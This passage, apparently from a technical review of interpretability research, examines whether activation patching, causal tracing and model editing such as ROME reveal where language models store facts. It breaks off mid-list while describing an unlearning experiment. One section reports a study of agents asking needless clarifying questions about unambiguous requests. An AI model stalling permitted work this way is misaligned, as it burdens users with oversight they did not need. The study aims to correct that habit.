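A patch along v changes the answer only if the two prompts differ along v and if moving along v can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that one direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the activation. Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x. The first and third units copy x, the second is always 0, and

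output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Here is what happens when we copy different parts of the run on x = 5 into the run on x = 1:

| Part copied | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
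| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the runs differ by 4 in the first unit, or 4/√2 along the direction. Adding that much of the direction raises both the first and second units by 2, and the change in the second unit raises the output by 4. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the first two units carry the number, although copying both in full does not change the output.

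Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To pick the right name, the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information, and the name movers read it a little later. The layer 8 MLP lies between them, but earlier work had found no significant contribution from it. Even so, patching a single direction in its neuron activations, found with DAS, cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP increased the difference by 8%.

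The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the cut fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. That part had no effect on its own. The direction had also worked on new names and sentence templates, so its effect did not come simply from memorizing examples. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trained MLP represents the order of the names.

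DAS did better on the residual stream after layer 8. Patching the direction it found there cut the difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the part that the name movers cannot read was removed. The direction was also close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues regard it as largely faithful to the model's computation.

They found the same illusion for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, although patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They link the illusion to the rank-one weight edits made by the ROME method.

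### What the two sides dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and describe these effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers do not use, so a meaningful direction will often have a component in those dimensions.

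To show this, they test the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal, by removing its disconnected part. Only 20% of the unit's effect survives, so the test would reject it, while the illusory direction keeps 40%. These figures depend on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If it is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep 100%, because the toy network's output depends on a single direction. Under either convention, the test cannot identify the illusory direction in this network, so the objection holds for the toy. It has less force for GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the test did separate the two cases.

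Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The 46.7% cut in logit difference changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, and a large percentage cut can reflect a small change in probability. For example, if the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. In GPT-2, however, the logit difference averaged about 3.5, so a 46.7% cut lowers the odds from roughly 33:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three with this effect would reliably change the answer.

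The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. Such training can find a direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer, and there may be many such directions.

Both sides accept the algebra, and they largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, but 4% in the MLP. They interpret the MLP result as a failure to find any relevant structure there. The two sides disagree about whether a successful intervention counts as a discovery about how the model computes if it uses a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

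The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who wants to control the model needs only the effect. A claim that the model uses a location concerns ordinary prompts, so Makelov and colleagues are right to ask for evidence that the route is normally active. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for refusals. An intervention that makes a model refuse supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not identify *the* refusal mechanism.

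### When a part does more than the whole

In the GPT-2 result, patching one direction in the MLP had a larger effect than patching the entire MLP activation that contains it. This turns out to be common. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) worked out when this happens and tested how much of it comes from training.

Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w be the gradient of the output score at the site, which they take halfway between the two activations. To first order (in a straight-line approximation), patching along a direction d changes the score by (w · d)(d · Δ). If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the whole activation space, then

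effect of the whole ≈ w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

So the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, and one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together have the opposite effect. The sum is exact in the toy network because the network is linear. Patching the first two units along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching them along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching both units leaves it unchanged.

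Patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation even when the direction does not isolate the concept and the rest of the activation contains no feature that opposes it. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Suppose the prompts differ only along the first axis, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both axes, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first axis, which is exactly the direction of the concept. The direction halfway between Δ and w has a larger effect, 1.207, because patching along it also moves the activation along the second axis, where the prompts do not differ. The direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207 only because it undoes that movement.

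When all prompt pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change in activation, the best single direction has

largest effect ÷ effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees the formula again gives 1.207. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output. At that angle the formula gives about 3.3, so a method that rewards larger effects could far exceed the whole.

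Their main test used 90 tasks and fourteen models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last vector at the last token, because copying all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. They trained one direction with DAS's usual cross-entropy objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the second prompt's answer. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, patching this direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the prompt. For each model, the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large.

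They then changed only the objective. Starting from the same initial directions, they penalized the squared difference between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the prompt. The median result was now within 3.0% of the effect of replacing the prompt, so most of the excess had come from the original objective. The size of a learned effect therefore depends heavily on the objective the researcher chooses, even with the same network, data and starting directions, though the close match itself is expected because the directions were trained to produce it.

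The prompts in the grammar tasks had differed in both the subject noun and whether it was singular or plural. To check whether an opposing feature could explain the excess, they used prompts that differed only in singular and plural, and the excess was about the same. It also persisted on new examples. On indirect objects with two names, the learned direction exceeded the whole in all 13 cases with held-out templates.

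DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites inside six small models. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the words "I cherished it". At layer 10, copying the whole activation at "cherished" had 0.09 times the effect of replacing the prompt, while copying only the direction DAS learned had 0.86 times the effect. With later attention patterns held fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09. The direction had apparently worked by making later heads attend more to "cherished", which the natural activation did not do. At 4,300 other sites, DAS found an effect where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although most of the effects DAS found there were small.

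Training that rewards a large effect will tend to find one whether or not the model normally uses the site, so the size of a learned effect is by itself little evidence that the model uses it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). This affects published comparisons such as those on CausalGym, a benchmark of localization methods, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect at the same site next to every learned effect.

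Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training, but it is imperfect because copying activations at only some positions mixes two runs. In Pythia-410M, doing this at two words of a review had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. A direction that has a larger effect than whole-state patching is also not necessarily wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated cut the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream.

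### Activations the model never produces

In the toy network, every real input gives hidden units of the form (x, 0, x), so the patched state (3, 2, 1) could never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching part of an activation often produces such unnatural states. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Swapping coordinates can produce points outside a region of almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In language models, Grant, Han and colleagues found measurable shifts away from natural activations with DAS, with sparse autoencoders and with patches along the average difference between two classes.

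Some of these shifts are harmless, such as those in dimensions that later layers do not use. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In their example, three units contribute to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second unit, and examples of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B example changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. The patch therefore confirms a hypothesis about class A through a mechanism that the network never uses for natural examples of that class. In a slightly larger version of the network, the same patch gives A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others, so a patch that works in the tested contexts can have a different effect in others.

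Grant and colleagues tried adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to the average of natural ones with the same values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions whose patches had shifted less in training also worked better on new classes. They acknowledge that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway. They also have no general way to tell which shifts are harmful, since that depends on the claim being made.

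### Alignment maps that learn the task themselves

DAS can only rotate an activation before swapping coordinates. If a concept is represented along a curve or in some more tangled way, a rotation could miss it, and a more flexible transformation might be needed. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the transformation, nearly any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough transformation can compute the right answer from the preserved information and then select an activation that makes the network output it, so the network need not carry out the algorithm itself.

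This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small invertible neural networks as maps and reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task with Pythia models whose weights were still random. They also matched the algorithm to trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that cannot do the task. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the intermediate results had seemed easy to find with rotations in the first two layers and much harder in the third. That difference disappeared with flexible maps, so the apparent location had depended on the kind of map.

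Rotations are much safer, though not completely safe. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance fairly closely, while an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that linear maps may also partly learn the task.

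Restricting maps to linear ones also assumes that models represent concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for language models for now.

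Testing on new data can reveal problems with some of these maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps failed, which suggests that they had memorized details of the training names. The same kind of test did not reveal that the direction in GPT-2's MLP was illusory, because an unused route can work just as well for new names as for old ones.

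## Whether the best place to edit is the place of storage

Editing might seem to settle the question about storage that patching leaves open, because it changes the model's weights. Some researchers infer that if a model stores a fact at site S, then S is the best place to edit it. Others find that an edit at S changed the fact and infer that the model stores it there.

The forward inference needs three premises:

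- The localization method found the storage site, and not just a place that information passes through.
- Changing the weights there is enough to change the answer, so no other copy keeps producing the old one.
- No other site allows an edit that works as well, covers as many rewordings and does as little damage.

The backward inference needs two others:

- The edit changed what the model had stored about the fact, rather than just outweighing it.
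- The same kind of edit would have failed, or done noticeably worse, at sites that do not store the fact.

Meng and colleagues used their traces to decide which MLP layers to edit, then took the success of the edits as confirmation that those layers store facts.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes a new key and value into W, the second matrix of an MLP block. To change the model's location for the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* for the tower and a value v\* for the new fact. It then replaces W with a matrix that returns v\* when given k\*.

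For the key, ROME puts "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the end of the name. For the value, gradient descent looks for the block output that makes "Paris" most likely as the answer. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the tower does not turn into something else. The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

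The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys are common, and C⁻¹ reduces the change's effect on those keys. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The change has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and k\* has length one. The output for another subject with key k then changes by (k\* · k)(v\* − Wk\*). A subject whose key is perpendicular to the Space Needle's is unaffected, and one whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with the Space Needle's gets a tenth of the change.

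This formula doesn't require W to have held the old fact. If layer 17 contributes nothing about the Space Needle's location, Wk\* is whatever the block outputs there, and the edit replaces it with v\*. Gradient descent finds v\* while the other layers run as usual, so v\* accounts for any "Seattle" they add and can be large enough to outweigh it.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false replacement facts. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they tried the edit at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the subject's last token, and success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to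 the peak in the traces.

That match is between two averages over many facts, so it does not show that a fact with an unusual trace needs an edit at an unusual layer.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They took the 652 CounterFact facts they had traced in GPT-J, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and applied ROME to each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success with

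rewrite score = [P(new answer after edit) − P(new answer before)] ÷ [1 − P(new answer before)]

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51 therefore scores 0.49 ÷ 0.98 = 0.5.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits at layer 6 work best on the facts with the strongest tracing effects at that layer, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect explained 1.6% on its own, and only 0.1 percentage points more once the layer was included.

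One objection is that the rewrite score left tracing little to predict. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so scores can't have varied much between facts edited at the same layer. Much of the 94.7% presumably comes from failures at the last layer.

The paraphrase results mostly rule out this objection, because the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in those scores. Tracing still explained just 0.1% on its own, and adding it to the layer raised the total to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also checked the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where knowing the location ought to help most. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zero ablation instead of tracing.

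### Five versions of the editing problem

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for this comparison, since tracing measures how well the model recovers a *true* answer. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each closer to tracing in some respect. They used ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers.

| Editing problem | Goal, for the Space Needle | Most that tracing added to the variance explained |
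|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Paris" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Seattle" likely even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Causal tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but shares tracing's noisy input and target. It helped there only with fine-tuning, and even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one. The result for erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because removing a fact would seem to depend on knowing where it is.

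These experiments are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, at least in models of up to 6 billion parameters and for short factual prompts. They are weaker evidence about storage, because nobody knew where GPT-J stored the 652 facts. Tracing may have missed the storage sites, or the storage sites may not be the best places to edit, and the experiments can't show which.

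The inference from a successful edit to the place of storage is weaker than the reverse. If ROME scores above 96% at nearly every layer, an edit at layer 6 is almost as likely to succeed when the fact is stored elsewhere, so its success is hardly evidence that the fact is stored at layer 6.

### Why an edit can work almost anywhere

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where activations carry a fact during a run is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights would alter the answer. On this view, even perfectly accurate traces may be no help in choosing where to edit.

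Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute, whether earlier or later. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers. This makes their position easier to defend, because if any middle layer could hold the fact, edits should succeed at all of them. But then a successful edit cannot show which middle layer holds the old fact. ROME also scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, well outside the middle. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their own suggestion is hard to square with the great damage that swapping a transformer's layers usually does, since that damage implies that where information enters the residual stream ought to matter.

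Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism, based on the dormant pathways that let a patched direction work in a layer the model does not use for the task. Given a vector of neuron activations x, ROME changes the block's output by (b · x)a, where a and b are the edit's column and row vectors. Makelov and colleagues compared this with an intervention on a single direction v, which replaces x with x − (v · x)v. This changes the output by −(v · x)Wv, where W is the matrix that maps the activations to the block's output. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could choose a v that made the two interventions very similar. When they removed the part of v that W maps to zero, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

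In those layers, ROME seems to detect the subject largely from neuron activity that did not affect the original matrix's output. It needs activations that differ for the Space Needle, which most layers should have while they process the name, and a block output that can push the answer towards "Paris". Neither requires the old fact to be in the layer. This is the best explanation so far of why edits succeed in so many layers. However, the close match was in layers after layer 17, the one ROME usually edits in this model, and Makelov and colleagues did not test paraphrases. They do not regard a dormant pathway as a fault in an edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

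Another possible reason for the mismatch is that a fact involves a subject and a relation, and a model may process them in different places. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced the relation instead and chose the fifth MLP layer for its edits. Chughtai and colleagues found that separate attention heads respond to the subject and the relation, which fits this idea. But nobody seems to have tested whether tracing both would predict where edits work.

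Tracing did help show where to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, and to the MLP blocks, which turned out to be better to edit than attention. Hase and colleagues credit it with both, but note that the evidence about tokens is again an average and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

### Truthfulness and random attention heads

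ROME edits single facts in MLP blocks. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch edited attention heads to change a broader behaviour, truthfulness, and tested whether the place where an edit works best is where the behaviour is stored. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

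Wang and Veitch started from an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the method adds to each selected head's activation a vector pointing from the average activation for untruthful answers to the average for truthful ones. They scored the resulting answers for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model could score well on truthfulness alone by refusing to answer.

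The 16 heads chosen by probing did much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect. This is good evidence by the usual standards, since many studies leave out the random control. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors, so a head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor vector. The random heads may have done worse because of their poor vectors rather than their location.

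Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the optimal intervention at each site, the most effective change that training could find there. They trained a small addition to the weights to make truthful answers more likely relative to untruthful ones. In a layer whose heads have outputs o, it changes the residual stream by

(a · o) × Wb

where W is the layer's output matrix and training sets the vectors a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, they forced b to be zero for all the others.

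With this kind of edit, training the 16 probed heads worked about as well as training the same output matrices throughout the model. Training the random heads that had failed before often worked as well too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the full training, though none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

In the single-head result, the restriction applies to b but not to a, so the edit writes through one head while its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A successful head may therefore mainly be passing on information from its neighbours. The comparison between probed and random heads is still fair, because a was unrestricted for both. Location also mattered to some extent, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. But showing that a very small edit at one head controls truthfulness does not establish that truthfulness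 is located there, because about a fifth of randomly chosen heads would pass the same test.

The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" even if not for what it writes. They warn that this is not rigorous evidence of localization either. One would naturally expect a probe trained on fixed answers to find heads that matter for scoring them.

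### Averages, single facts and current practice

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used it to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, though it also compared eight candidate bands directly. *Moir* (2026) used it on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, and found that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14.

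Some recent results support using tracing to choose where to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In a model that handles both images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with a default of the last three. Choosing by tracing raised one measure of fine-grained generalization from 70.9 to 75.0 but lowered the matching measure of specificity from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers are also a weak baseline, since ROME does badly in GPT-J's final layers too.

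In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that causal tracing predicted where edits would succeed much better in LLaDA than in Dream. Both are masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in stages instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo located factual recall in each model by causal tracing, gradient scores and zeroing MLP outputs. They then applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at different depths and measured its success. Across LLaDA's layers, tracing effects and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had faded.

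The three localization methods agreed in both models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Dream's low figure is therefore unlikely to be specific to tracing, and the agreement between methods did not make them a better guide to editing. The 0.98 for LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers averaged over many facts. Tracing can identify the right region of a model to edit in general and still be useless for distinguishing one fact from another. Park and Jo found that the last subject token was the best place to edit, as Meng and colleagues had.

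The trace may not give a stable answer for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded, so an editor who relied on the trace could choose different layers for the same fact.

Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying every four-layer window on 500 facts and keeping the best. That seems the sensible policy for anyone who wants a good edit, since it directly measures how well the edits work.

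### Where an edited fact takes effect

Researchers can also ask which components produce the new answer after an edit, instead of where the model held the fact before it. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) did this for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They scored each attention and MLP output by how much adding it to the residual stream raised the log-probability of an answer, then compared the scores before and after editing.

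They found a similar pattern for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that only puts the new fact in the prompt. Attention in the middle and late layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one. ROME had changed only the MLP weights of layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, and prompting had changed no weights. The components that produce an edited answer may therefore differ from the edited ones, as we would expect if attention carries the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt.

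Cao and colleagues then used these scores to decide where to steer the model by changing its activations as it ran, without changing its weights. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, whose layers they number from 0 to 47. The score averages success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases, on unrelated facts and on two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new answer.

| Layers steered | Average score |
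|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.277 |
| 0–25 | 0.598 |
| 15–40 | 0.958 |
| 20–36 | 0.952 |
| 22–47 | 0.956 |
| 31–47 | 0.958 |

Attribution after the edit correctly ruled out the early layers, but it did not pick out one site. The windows 15–40 and 31–47 scored the same although they share only ten layers. Steering MLP outputs alone barely worked in any window, even though ROME makes its edits in MLP blocks. This also suggests that the best site depends on the kind of intervention as well as on the model.

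### Localized fine-tuning of agents

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested the forward inference on a behaviour, their agents' habit of asking needless questions. An agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam would ask which draft the user meant, even though there was only one such draft. A good correction stops these questions but keeps the ones the agent should ask when a request is ambiguous.

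They first located the decision to ask. In each of five models, they moved the activation at one layer along a direction found with a probe, which turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. Random directions changed at most one case in any model, but they were tested with a milder version of the procedure, so this control is weaker than it looks. In that version, the probe's own direction changed only 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth. The results are still good evidence that the models use these locations.

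Then they fine-tuned each model on the same corrections, once changing only a band of layers around that location and once changing all layers. A model passed if it needed at least 50% less oversight, by two measures, and lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability. They repeated the whole process three times for every model except Gemma.

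| Model | Runs passed, located band only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Localized training was clearly better than training all layers only on Qwen, where training all layers made the model drop too many legitimate questions. On Gemma, the localized version stopped asking questions, and on Mistral-Nemo it lost between 51 and 92 of them. So a site can control a decision almost completely during a run and still be a poor place to train the model to make better decisions.

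Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from localized training. Their first rule, which they wrote down before the test, was that it would work if the direction for asking was nearly perpendicular to a direction for the style of the reply. OLMo-3 met this condition more clearly than Qwen did, but the result was the opposite of the prediction. A second rule, based on the location's depth in the network, failed on Phi-4, and they declined to fit a third to the same five models.

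The width of the band seems to matter as well as its position. On Gemma, 3 layers were too few to learn the corrections, training 8 to 12 taught the model never to ask, and training 18 of its 26 layers taught it to ask only when it should. The localized version also trained far fewer weights than the full one (3.3 million against 15 million on Qwen). It was compared with training all layers, not with training another band of the same width, so its success on Qwen may have come from training fewer weights rather than the right ones.

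## Tests on models whose storage location is known

Hase and colleagues could not check causal tracing against the true storage sites, because nobody knew where GPT-J stores its facts. Checking one localization method against another is circular, as *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out, because it measures whether the two methods agree and not whether either is right. In the Space Needle example, two methods could agree on the layer-30 head that copies the city and both miss the weights in layers 5 and 6.

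Planted storage avoids the circularity. Experimenters choose some weights, then teach the model something new while letting only those weights change, so they know where the new information is stored before they run any localization method.

### How to plant a fact

Ordinary training adjusts every weight a little in response to each piece of text. Gradient masking multiplies each adjustment by 1 for the chosen weights and by 0 for the rest:

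new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

*Gradient Routing* (2024) made the gradient mask depend on the data, so that different kinds of text can train different parts of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a variant that masks the gradients of weights instead of those of activations. SGTM did less harm to the model's other knowledge than the earlier method did, and kept more of the targeted knowledge out of the weights that weren't meant to store it.

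The mask limits which weights learn from a text, but the whole model still processes it. Weights that learn to produce "Seattle" can still rely on the rest of the model to recognise the Space Needle and represent the concept of a city.

If experimenters add a fact after all other training and update only a chosen set of weights, the models before and after differ only in those weights. The fact must therefore be stored among them, though it may not use them all.

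### How well localization methods find planted neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested five localization methods on sentences they had stored in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on earlier data. For each sentence, they picked 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used each method to select the 1% of neurons in each layer that it ranked as most important for the sentence.

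Two of the methods came from network pruning. Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a mask over all the neurons at once, looking for a small set that still lets the model recite the sentence. The other three score neurons individually, by ablating them one at a time, by integrated gradients, or by the size of what each neuron writes. This is the percentage of planted neurons that each method found:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
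|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Size of what the neuron writes | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Chang and colleagues emphasize that every method beat chance. But each method selected as many neurons as the experimenters had planted, so the percentage of planted neurons it found is also the percentage of its selections that were correct. In GPT-2 XL, about 96% of the neurons that integrated gradients selected were wrong. Selection by integrated gradients multiplied the odds that a neuron was planted by about 4.4, and selection by Hard Concrete multiplied them by about 42. The starting odds were 1 to 99, so even a neuron that Hard Concrete selected was probably not a planted one.

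The methods may perform somewhat better than measured, because some of the chosen neurons may not have stored anything. A neuron that barely activates during the sentence can contribute almost nothing to it, however much training changes the neuron's outgoing weights. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some trained weights may not matter, and they repeated the test with only 0.1% of neurons, which makes it less likely that some stored nothing. Hard Concrete then found 47.5% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL and integrated gradients found 13.8%, compared with 0.1% for random choice.

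A second test used texts that the models had memorized in their original training: 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including famous quotations, poems, software licences and the digits of pi. Nobody knows where the models store these, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that each method named for one text and measured how well the model could still recite that text and all the others. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing the top 0.5% of neurons in each layer except the lowest had these effects:

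| Method | Fall in accuracy on the target text (points) | Average fall on other memorized texts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Size of what the neuron writes | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The specificity is poor. The second column is an average over about 500 texts, so removing a little over half of one text lowered the model's accuracy on the others by about a seventh on average. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete chose tended to damage related texts. Deleting one postal address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. The method may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them. This second test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

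### Unlearning in the right place and the wrong one

Unlearning means further training a model to lose some of its knowledge while keeping the rest. Many methods first look for the weights that store the knowledge to be removed, then change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding these weights with random choice, allowing each to change 10% of the neurons' outgoing weight vectors. Random choice gave the best results in both models tested.

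The methods might have done badly because they found the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge and supplied the right ones. They used 4,000 questions and answers about authors who do not exist, and Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the whole model on 90% of the questions, which it should remember.
2. Choose 10% of the outgoing weight vectors at random, and train only these on the remaining questions, which it should later forget.
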